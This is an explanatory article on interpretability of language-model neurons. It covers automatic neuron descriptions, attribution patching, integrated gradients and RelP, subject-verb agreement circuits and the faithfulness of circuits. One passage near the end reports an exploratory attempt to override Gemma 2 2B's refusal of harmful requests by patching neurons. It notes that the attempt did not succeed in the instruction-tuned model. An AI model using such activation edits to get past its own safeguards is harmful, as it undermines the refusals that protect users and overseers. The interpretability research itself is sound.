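| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

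In Llama and Mistral, altering the Wasserstein neurons lowered TSE scores nearly to chance, although the control did just as much damage to prediction overall. BLiMP scores fell by only about 4 to 5 points, so the damage is severe for some constructions but mild for grammar in general. On eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, Llama's error rate rose by an average of about 4 points with the Wasserstein neurons altered and about 11 with the control, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the grammar results. The results for Qwen3 are less clear, since each intervention did more harm than the other on four of the eight tests.

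In a further experiment, they reversed the sign of the negative values after the nonlinearity in the top 2 per cent of Llama's neurons. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas setting the same values to zero only about doubled it. Reversing a value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so it should do some extra damage, but the increase is far too large for that alone to explain. Setting the positive values to zero did more harm than setting the negative ones to zero. Top activations therefore capture a large part of what these neurons contribute, but a description based on top activations alone would miss much of the neurons' role in grammar.

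## Automatic neuron descriptions and the error that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Researchers worked out the roles of the "an" neuron and the entropy neurons largely by hand, which is impractical for a whole model. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 307,200 neurons. An expert annotator in a later study took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace one person would need more than 18,000 hours to describe them all. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 to write the descriptions and then to check them.

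### Explain, simulate, score

The procedure has three steps. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first in detail.

1. **Explain.** Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and find the five with the neuron's highest activations. GPT-4, as the "explainer", receives these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation rescaled to between 0 and 10, and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.
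2. **Simulate.** A second copy of GPT-4, the "simulator", receives the description and some new excerpts, but no activations. It predicts the activation at every token. The prediction is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives each one. If it gives 10 a probability of 0.6, 5 a probability of 0.2 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the prediction is 7.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's true activations.

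If $s_t$ is the predicted activation at token $t$ and $a_t$ is the true one, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of text may contain no strong activations. The new excerpts therefore usually include both random ones and ones with strong activations.

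A made-up neuron shows what the score rewards. Suppose that it fires on the years of famous battles, and that the test consists of one strongly activating excerpt, "William won in 1066", and one random excerpt, "the soup was cold":

| Token | True activation | Prediction from "numbers" | Prediction from "medieval history" |
|---|---|---|---|
| William | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| won | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 5 |
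| 1066 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| the, soup, was, cold | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Score | | 1 | 0.38 |

The description "medieval history" doesn't identify the right token, and scores 0.38 only because it fits one excerpt and not the other. "Numbers" gets a perfect score even though the neuron activates on almost no numbers, because the random excerpt happens to contain none. The score therefore barely penalises overly broad descriptions unless the test includes text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron.

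Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's predictions moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They compared this with the effect of replacing the activations with the neuron's average:

$$1 - \frac{\text{divergence with simulated activations}}{\text{divergence with average activation}}.$$

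If the simulated activations cause a divergence of 0.002 and the average causes 0.008, the score is 0.75. This version takes a lot of computation. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable proxy.

### Most descriptions scored badly

OpenAI's summary of its paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. That is about 1 neuron in 300, and OpenAI calls most of these neurons "not very interesting". The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and the average was 0.151. The best-described neurons were mostly in the early layers. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people.

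A low score has at least three possible causes: the neuron has no short description, the explainer missed it, or the simulator couldn't apply it. Lee and colleagues tested whether the format of the examples was holding the explainer back. A list of tokens and activations is hard to read, so they instead gave the explainer the plain excerpts followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the margin of error. The format of the examples therefore explains little of GPT-4's poor performance.

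Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in a layer's activations that would score higher than its neurons. They started with random directions, then alternated between writing a new description of each one and adjusting the direction to raise its score under that description. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the explainer and simulator can do well on some directions, but not that GPT-2 uses those directions, because the procedure optimized them to be easy to describe.

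Even a description with a perfect score would leave out what the neuron does downstream. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Its activations and description would be the same in either case.

### Descriptions for both poles in Llama

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied a modified version of the procedure to all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. The work comes from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems. Because Llama's MLPs are gated, the researchers collected examples and produced descriptions separately for each neuron's positive and negative poles.

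A neuron's positive and negative poles are sometimes related. One neuron's strongest negative activations are on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its strongest positive activations are on text about the "eastern sierra" and the east coast, and on a time stamp ending in "-0500", the offset for US Eastern time. A single list of examples ranked by absolute activation would have mixed the two groups.

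The largest change was to write many descriptions for each pole and keep the best. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, five attempts scored as follows:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Tokens with specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Specific terms related to technical information | 0.01 |
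| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

Every attempt used the same kind of examples and the same kind of explainer, so this neuron could easily have looked inexplicable after a single attempt. Some neurons in GPT-2 XL may have low scores for the same reason.

Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, to write 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best ones. They used the fine-tuned model to write 25 descriptions per pole for every neuron in Llama. Scoring so many descriptions required a faster simulator than GPT-4, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the activation at every token in one pass, first from randomly chosen descriptions and then from the best ones. They scored each description on 25 new excerpts, 20 with the pole's strongest activations and 5 chosen at random. The whole project cost about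 $21,000, or less than 5 cents per neuron.

For 100 random neurons, the researchers compared the automatic descriptions with those written by an expert on their team, who could see the scores and revise. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human, who wrote about three descriptions per neuron while the machine had 25 attempts. Choosing the best of 25 can also inflate a score through luck, but the researchers guarded against this by using fresh excerpts for the comparison. In a separate check, scores fell by only 0.04 on average on new excerpts.

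The choice of simulator affects the scores much more. Choi and colleagues scored the same 100 neurons again with a larger Llama model, prompted rather than fine-tuned. Scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The fine-tuned simulator may be better at the task, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have learned links between wording and activations that make no sense to people. Either way, the difference between 0.61 and GPT-2 XL's average of 0.151 doesn't show that Llama's neurons are four times as easy to describe.

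### Bible verses and decimal numbers

Llama 3.1 8B tends to answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. Transluce investigated this mistake with Monitor, an interface built on the neuron descriptions. Monitor calculates an attribution score for each neuron, which estimates how much it contributed to a chosen output, then groups high-scoring neurons with similar descriptions. The user can silence or strengthen a whole group and ask the question again.

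Two of the neuron groups behind the wrong answer had descriptions about Bible verses and about dates. Llama may be treating the numbers as verses or dates, which would put 9.11 after 9.8, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September. When Transluce silenced such neurons, Llama compared the numbers correctly more often.

Silencing the neurons and observing the answer gives much better evidence than a high correlation score, because it tests the effect of changing the activations. The result shows that the silenced neurons, as a group, contribute to the mistake, but not that Llama treats the numbers as Bible verses. That depends on whether the descriptions fit the neurons' activity on this question.

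There is some reason to doubt that the descriptions capture everything the neurons respond to. Choi and colleagues wrote them from each neuron's strongest activations, and they note that neurons with high attribution scores often have activations below that range. They also mention "bible" neurons that are active on text with no connection to the Bible, and suggest superposition as a possible reason. A neuron might, for example, respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark. If Bible references activated it most strongly, its description would mention only the Bible, though it would also fire on version numbers, times and decimals. Silencing the neuron could fix the mistake whether it responds to the Bible or to this number format. Measuring its activation on version numbers and on biblical text without verse numbers could help distinguish between the two.

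It also matters which numbers a test of accuracy includes. Suppose that silencing the neurons merely made Llama favour whichever number has fewer digits:

| Pair | Larger number | Answer if ordered like verses | Answer if fewer digits wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| 9.1 and 9.12 | 9.12 | 9.12 | 9.1 |

Accuracy on pairs like the first would improve even though the model had swapped one bad rule for another. If silencing the neurons removes a confusion with verses, accuracy should rise on the first kind of pair and stay the same on the second. The test also needs the usual comparison with other neurons with similar activations.

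The mechanism must also involve attention, because the two numbers are at different positions in the prompt and an MLP can't compare them until attention has brought information about them together. A list of neurons ranked by attribution doesn't show which attention heads do this, or whether an earlier head already gets the ordering wrong and the neurons only pass the mistake on.

### Examples that a description leaves out

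A neuron's strongest examples depend on the text that researchers search. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a unit in BERT, an older language model, could appear to have one simple meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. They called this an interpretability illusion. Each dataset covers a narrow range of sentences, so it may contain examples of only one of the things that activate the unit. Splitting a single dataset in half would not reveal the problem, because both halves would have the same gaps. This is a particular concern for descriptions like those of GPT-2 XL's neurons, which were written and tested on excerpts from the same kind of text. Choi and colleagues reduced the risk somewhat by combining a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text.

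Rare responses are easy to miss even within one dataset. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small for which examples of the main behaviour outnumber those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. If strong examples came up at random in that proportion, a set of five would contain no example of the second behaviour about 91 per cent of the time, and a set of 20 would contain none about 67 per cent of the time.

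To fix this, Foote automatically sorts the examples by what caused the neuron to fire. A GPT-2 neuron multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight, then adds the products and a bias term. Foote keeps the list of products and calls it a neuron embedding. With made-up weights of (2, 3), the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 2) both give products that sum to 6, so the neuron responds equally to both. But their embeddings, (6, 0) and (0, 6), are perpendicular, so the two examples go into separate groups.

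Foote collected up to 100 examples for each neuron in GPT-2 Small, including any with at least 75 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups of examples, including two that both concerned numbers of events. Across the model, the median distance was 0.21 within a group and 0.73 between groups, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. When he grouped the examples by input alone, without the neuron's weights, the distances were 0.31 and 0.63. The weights therefore help to separate the examples, although a person might not see different meanings in well-separated groups. Foote found that many neurons have several distinct but related behaviours, which is a milder form of polysemanticity than responding to unrelated things.

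### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons more strictly. They first treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that refers to a certain concept and on no other text. The description "numbers" for the made-up neuron above would fail if a test included a number that wasn't the year of a battle, even if its correlation score were high.

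Among the 0.6 per cent of neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. Neurons often failed to fire on text that fitted their descriptions, and often fired on text that didn't. Someone who uses the descriptions to search for neurons, as in Monitor, needs to know how often a neuron labelled "Bible verses" fires on something else, even if firing on all and only the text described is arguably a harsh standard for a short summary.

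In the second test, Huang and colleagues treated the description as a causal claim. If a neuron carries information about a concept to the rest of the model, changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept. They found no evidence that the neurons had this role. Redundancy may be part of the reason, as it may be for the French neuron in the largest Pythia model. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Monitor's, which came from silencing many neurons together, but it means that a high score is no evidence that a neuron matters on its own.

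Atkinson and Feucht point out that many of the highest-scoring descriptions are extremely vague, and two readers could disagree about which texts fit them. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to write explanations in a language with exact rules, such as a programming language. This would suit a neuron that fires on "ab" inside a word, but it is hard to imagine a short program that identifies text about medieval history.

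The low scores and failed tests also don't show how much of the problem comes from the neurons and how much from the descriptions. Even so, researchers have used automatic descriptions to label the neurons in circuits, where a wrong label can make an accurate circuit diagram misleading.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

If many neurons respond to several things, giving them several descriptions is an obvious improvement. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a series of language-model agents. The first writes long, inclusive descriptions of a neuron's strongest examples. The second splits these into single conditions, such as "fires on the # symbol". The system then groups conditions with similar wording and takes one from each group. A final agent rewrites each of these for up to five rounds, producing eight candidates per round and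 using the scores of earlier versions as a guide. The scores are again correlations between true and simulated activations.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Layer | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 5.53 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| 20 | 4.70 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| 31 | 4.48 | 0.364 | 0.411 |

Neurons in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5 descriptions each, with scores between 0.55 and 0.66 after rewriting. Rewriting raised the average score in every layer tested, by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. Some improvement is to be expected with up to 40 candidates for each description.

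Both columns of scores come from versions of the system that split the descriptions, so they measure only the benefit of rewriting, not whether several descriptions predict a neuron's activations better than one. Liu and colleagues compare their system with Choi and colleagues' single descriptions by printing examples of each, without scores. They also chose the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which may well have more varied responses than most.

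The number of descriptions isn't a reliable count of a neuron's meanings either, because the system groups conditions by their wording, not by the texts that activate the neuron. For example, one neuron in layer 5 has six final descriptions. Two of them are roughly "the # character at the start of a Python comment" and "the first character of a line that begins a comment", which often refer to the same character.

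For neuron 12085 in the same layer, the single description arguably works better. It describes the neuron as responding to the names of certain US cities, often near a reference to a university, and lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman, Stillwater and others, which are mostly college towns. NeuronScope's three descriptions are the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world, in any language. Each category contains most or all of the one before, and the last is so broad that it implies strong activations on "Paris" and "Tokyo". Measuring the neuron's activations on a list of large cities and a list of college towns would quickly show which description is more accurate.

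## How few neurons carry subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tried to find out how many neurons a model needs for a single decision. They studied subject-verb agreement, the rule that "The secretaries near the cars" takes "have" and "The secretary near the cars" takes "has". Agreement is a convenient test because there is only one right answer and a small change to the prompt reverses it. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to favour the right verb almost as strongly as the whole model does. The meaning of this number depends on how they chose the 200 neurons and what they did to the others.

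### The agreement benchmark

They took four sentence templates from an existing benchmark:

| Template | Prompt | Verb | Changed prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
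| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

In the last two templates, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. That noun is the same in both prompts, so it can't be why the verb changes.

For each template, they used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the result. Their measure, $m$, is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. If "have" is correct and its logit is 14, and the logit of "has" is 10, $m$ is 4.

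A circuit in this test is a set of neurons at particular positions, so a neuron that matters at both "secretaries" and "near" counts twice. The prompt about secretaries has six positions, including the marker at the start of the text, so there are about 2.8 million candidate pairs of neuron and position.

To test a circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every neuron outside it and left the attention layers running. Two scores then compare the result with the full model:

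$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit removed}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{none}}$ is the value of $m$ with every neuron set to its average, and each $m$ is averaged over the test prompts. Suppose $m$ is 4 in the full model and $m_{\text{none}}$ is 1. If keeping only the circuit gives 3.7, faithfulness is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If removing only the circuit gives 1.3, completeness is 0.3/3 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

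Both scores are necessary because other neurons may be able to do the circuit's job. Removing the circuit might then lower $m$ only to 3.4, for a completeness of 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out neurons favouring the wrong verb might reach an $m$ of 4.6, for a faithfulness of 1.2.

### Activation difference times gradient

Patching 2.8 million candidates one at a time would be far too slow, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient of $m$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation increases slightly. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts:

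$$\text{score} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the activation on the original prompt and $a'$ the activation on the changed one. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all neurons at once. Scoring every neuron on a pair of prompts therefore takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass.

Three made-up neurons show why both factors matter:

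| Neuron | Plural subject | Singular subject | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural detector | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Small difference | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always active | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The plural detector has a gradient of 0.01, so it has almost no influence on the verb, even though a search for discriminative neurons could easily rank it first. Its output vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use for this choice. The neuron with the small difference matters over ten times as much. The neuron that is always active has the largest gradient, but it can't explain why the model chooses different verbs for the two prompts.

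### Integrated gradients

A neuron can influence $m$ even when its gradient is near zero, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes in activation. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 for every unit of a neuron's activation up to 2, then stays flat. At an activation of 6, the gradient is 0, but patching in an activation of 0 would lower $m$ by 2.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over the whole range between the two activations:

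$$\text{score} = (a - a')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + \alpha(a - a')}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the range and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. The score is 6 × 1/3 = 2, which is exactly right. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of steps. With ten steps, at 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 6, three of the ten gradients are 1, so the score is 6 × 3/10 = 1.8.

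Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which took ten backward passes. They also note that the original method moved gradually from one network input to another, and that researchers have adapted it to neurons in several ways that don't necessarily keep its mathematical guarantees.

### RelP

RelP, or relevance patching, needs only one backward pass but changes how that pass works. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues adapted it in *RelP* (2025) from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its parts, one layer at a time. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons.

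The model runs forward as usual. In the backward pass, RelP treats three quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the current prompt:

- the number by which each normalisation divides the residual stream
- the factor $\sigma(g)$ in $\text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$
- the attention weights, which set how much information each position takes from the others.

Freezing the sigmoid factor in SiLU helps where the curve is flat. At $g = -1.28$, SiLU has a value of −0.28 but a slope of zero. The ordinary gradient therefore gives the gate input an effect of zero, although setting that input to zero would change SiLU's output by 0.28. RelP multiplies the input by the frozen factor, $\sigma(-1.28) = 0.22$, which gives −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

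A gated MLP also multiplies the gate term by the up input, and RelP halves the gradients through this product. If the gate term is 3 and the up input is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each term by its gradient credits the gate with 3 × 2 = 6 and the up input with 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12. Halving both makes the total equal the activation. Without this "half rule", the total would double at every gated MLP on a path, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times the correct credit.

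Freezing these quantities also hides some real effects, such as how GPT-2's entropy neurons affect the final normalisation and how neuron 3594 affects attention. But Arora and colleagues tested their circuits in the original model, with nothing frozen, so faithfulness would be lower if RelP had missed neurons that agreement depends on.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which one of two people gives the other an object and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimates' correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the other seven models. These scores are for whole MLP blocks and don't measure how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

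RelP doesn't always have an advantage either. On a five-task benchmark that also concerns large components, Arora and colleagues measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In Llama 3.1, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as the best method based on ordinary gradients. Two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

### About 200 neurons

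To find the agreement circuits, the researchers kept the $k$ highest-scoring candidates and varied $k$. Using integrated gradients, they first compared two places to measure the MLP. Much earlier work had measured its output, after the down-projection. Measuring the neurons' activations before the down-projection gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

A neuron's output vector generally has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Keeping the neuron therefore adds one item to the circuit, while keeping its whole contribution to the MLP's output could take thousands of coordinates. The high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, but the high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

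Switching from integrated gradients to RelP shrank the circuits further. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. For the prompt about secretaries, that would be fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the candidate neurons. The paper's abstract gives the number as roughly 100, so it's best to treat the count as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

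Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the obvious alternative, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using a public set trained for Llama. Each SAE has eight times as many units as the vectors it reconstructs have dimensions. Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE units with integrated gradients, and about the same size with RelP. The comparison favors the SAEs, because a circuit could include an SAE's whole error term as a single item.

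In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, measuring before the down-projection again made circuits much smaller, by about 100 times in the 2B model, and neurons came close to matching SAEs. Using SAEs with about four times as many units made little difference in the 2B model. For agreement, SAEs don't seem to shrink circuits enough to justify the extra training. However, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

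In a circuit of 500 neurons for the template with a prepositional phrase, the most important neurons at the subject and the preposition were generally in the middle layers and distinguish singular from plural nouns. At the last word before the verb, the most important neurons were in very late layers and distinguish verb forms. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, for example, has a negative pole that fires on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive pole fires less cleanly on what appear to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

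The automatic descriptions would have helped little in finding these roles. The description of that neuron's negative pole begins "direct references to objects or concepts", with no mention of plurals. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, but its description begins "words indicating qualities or categories". The researchers identified both patterns by reading the examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

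### Without matched pairs

Most behaviours don't come with neatly matched prompts, so Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking with only the original prompt from each pair. They replaced the activation on the changed prompt with zero, which reduces the simplest score to the activation times its gradient. For the three made-up neurons, the scores become:

| Neuron | With a matched prompt | Without one |
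|---|---|---|
| Plural detector | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Small difference | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Always active | 0 | 4.5 |

The neuron that is always active now ranks first. Including it doesn't help the circuit, because mean ablation leaves a constant neuron unchanged. The main results still held. Circuits made of neurons were much smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. These results also held when the researchers set the excluded neurons to zero instead of to their averages.

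This only partly tests messy, real-world conditions, because the prompts still came from templates and the researchers still measured the difference between the logits of two known verbs. For an open-ended behaviour such as flattery, it's much less clear which logits to compare. The researchers also scored connections between neurons and applied the method to questions about state capitals.

### A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B

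In a project that took about 20 hours, one researcher scored the 239,616 neurons of Gemma 2 2B by multiplying each neuron's activation difference between prompts by its gradient. Copying activations from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from 0.07 per cent to 15.4 per cent, though "Austin" remained slightly more likely. The scores had predicted a logit increase of 7.7. This was too high because the prediction added up estimates for small changes, and the model's response to a large change isn't linear.

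The answer changed to "Sacramento" in 9 of 12 runs that used neurons from several layers, and as few as five late-layer neurons could be enough to change it. In another test, which used prompts that get a model to engage with harmful requests, patching 100 selected neurons moved the logit difference by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons.

A method that searches 239,616 neurons for those with the largest estimated effect should beat a random choice even if no neuron has a clear function, so the comparison with random neurons is only limited evidence that the method finds neurons with clear functions. More interestingly, high-scoring neurons tended to have sharper peaks of activation, averaging 7.95 standard deviations compared with 4.13 for all neurons, which may make them easier to interpret. But the results came from a few prompts, and the researcher called them exploratory and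 was unsure how far they would generalise. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, patching even 2,000 neurons didn't overcome the model's refusal.

### What a faithful circuit can leave out

High scores on both tests don't guarantee that a circuit explains what the full model does. Suppose four neurons contribute additively to $m$: +2 from A, +2 from B, +4 from C and −4 from D, for a total of 4.

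| Circuit | $m$ with only the circuit | Faithfulness | $m$ without the circuit | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two circuits with no neurons in common get perfect scores. The circuit with only C is smaller, so a search for the smallest circuit would select it, even though D cancels C in the full model. An accurate account would have to mention all four neurons. Arora and colleagues' lists of top neurons include some with negative scores, so neurons like D have a reasonable chance of being in the circuit, but neither score measures whether they are included.

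The problem is more serious when researchers optimise a circuit directly for small size and good performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small weight-sparse models trained on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. For each of 20 simple tasks, they trained a mask to delete as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the task loss below a target. They froze the deleted parts at their average values.

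The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance, so the models depended on them.

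There is better evidence that another circuit reflects the full model. This circuit determines whether to close one or two levels of brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If the full model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake that they hadn't used to find it.

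In February 2026, a replication on models trained on simple stories again produced small, readable circuits, but also showed how they can be unfaithful. In the first test, the circuit had to perform a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for a similar loss on the real task. There was no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search had assembled one from parts with other uses.

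Other circuits performed real tasks differently from the full model. In one, an attention head that normally focuses on the person's name spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because the remaining parts of the head responded almost only to names. In another, a unit that fires on male names in the full model had a negative activation on female names instead, so a label based on its activity in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

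The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In all the sentences used to find the circuits, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by using the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave it a probability near zero.

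These experiments set deleted parts to zero rather than to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful than OpenAI's. The agreement circuits should also be less vulnerable, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects in the full model and didn't train a mask to maximise the final score. But they tested each circuit on the same kind of sentence they used to find it. In "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is also the first noun, so a circuit could score well by tracking the first noun. Testing it on "Near the cars, the secretaries" would show whether it follows the subject.

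A stricter test would also vary the values of the neurons outside the circuit. If those neurons are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter whether they are set to their averages or to values from unrelated text. Gao and colleagues report that in early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass than mean ablation.

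## Tracing neuron to neuron from Dallas to Austin

The agreement circuits are lists of neurons and don't show how one neuron affects another. Those connections are needed to find out whether a model reaches an answer in steps. Arora and colleagues traced them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could first identify the state as Texas and then identify the capital of Texas as Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. It answers immediately, so any intermediate step has to take place in its activations.

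### Scoring the neurons

The trace starts from the sum of the five highest logits for the first token of the answer. There is no matched prompt, so each neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the RelP gradient of this sum. The researchers kept neurons that scored at least 0.5 per cent of the sum.

The drawback of using a sum is that it doesn't show whether a neuron favours one token over another. Suppose "Austin" and "Texas" are both among the five tokens. A neuron that adds 0.2 to all five logits scores 1.0, although it doesn't favour "Austin" over "Texas". A neuron that adds 0.5 to "Austin" and subtracts 0.5 from "Texas" scores 0 and drops out, although it helps the model choose "Austin".

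### Attribution flow

The score for a connection works the same way, with a later neuron in place of the logits. If the source neuron has activation $a_s$ and the target neuron $a_t$, the source supplies

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

of the target's activation. This number is hard to compare across targets, because supplying 1.2 to a neuron that barely affects the answer matters little. Arora and colleagues therefore convert it into an attribution flow:

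$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{e_{s \to t}}{a_t} \times c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the target's own score, its contribution to the logits. Suppose that the source supplies 1.2 of a target's activation of 3.0, and that the target contributes 0.5 to the logits. The source is responsible for 1.2/3.0, or 40 per cent, of the target's activation, so 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the logits flows along this connection.

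Dividing by the target's activation also gives the share the correct sign at both poles. If the target's activation is −3.0 and the source contributes −1.2 of it, the source's share is 40 per cent. Without the division, the source's negative contribution would seem to oppose the target, although it pushes the target further towards its negative pole.

### Direct and total effects between neurons

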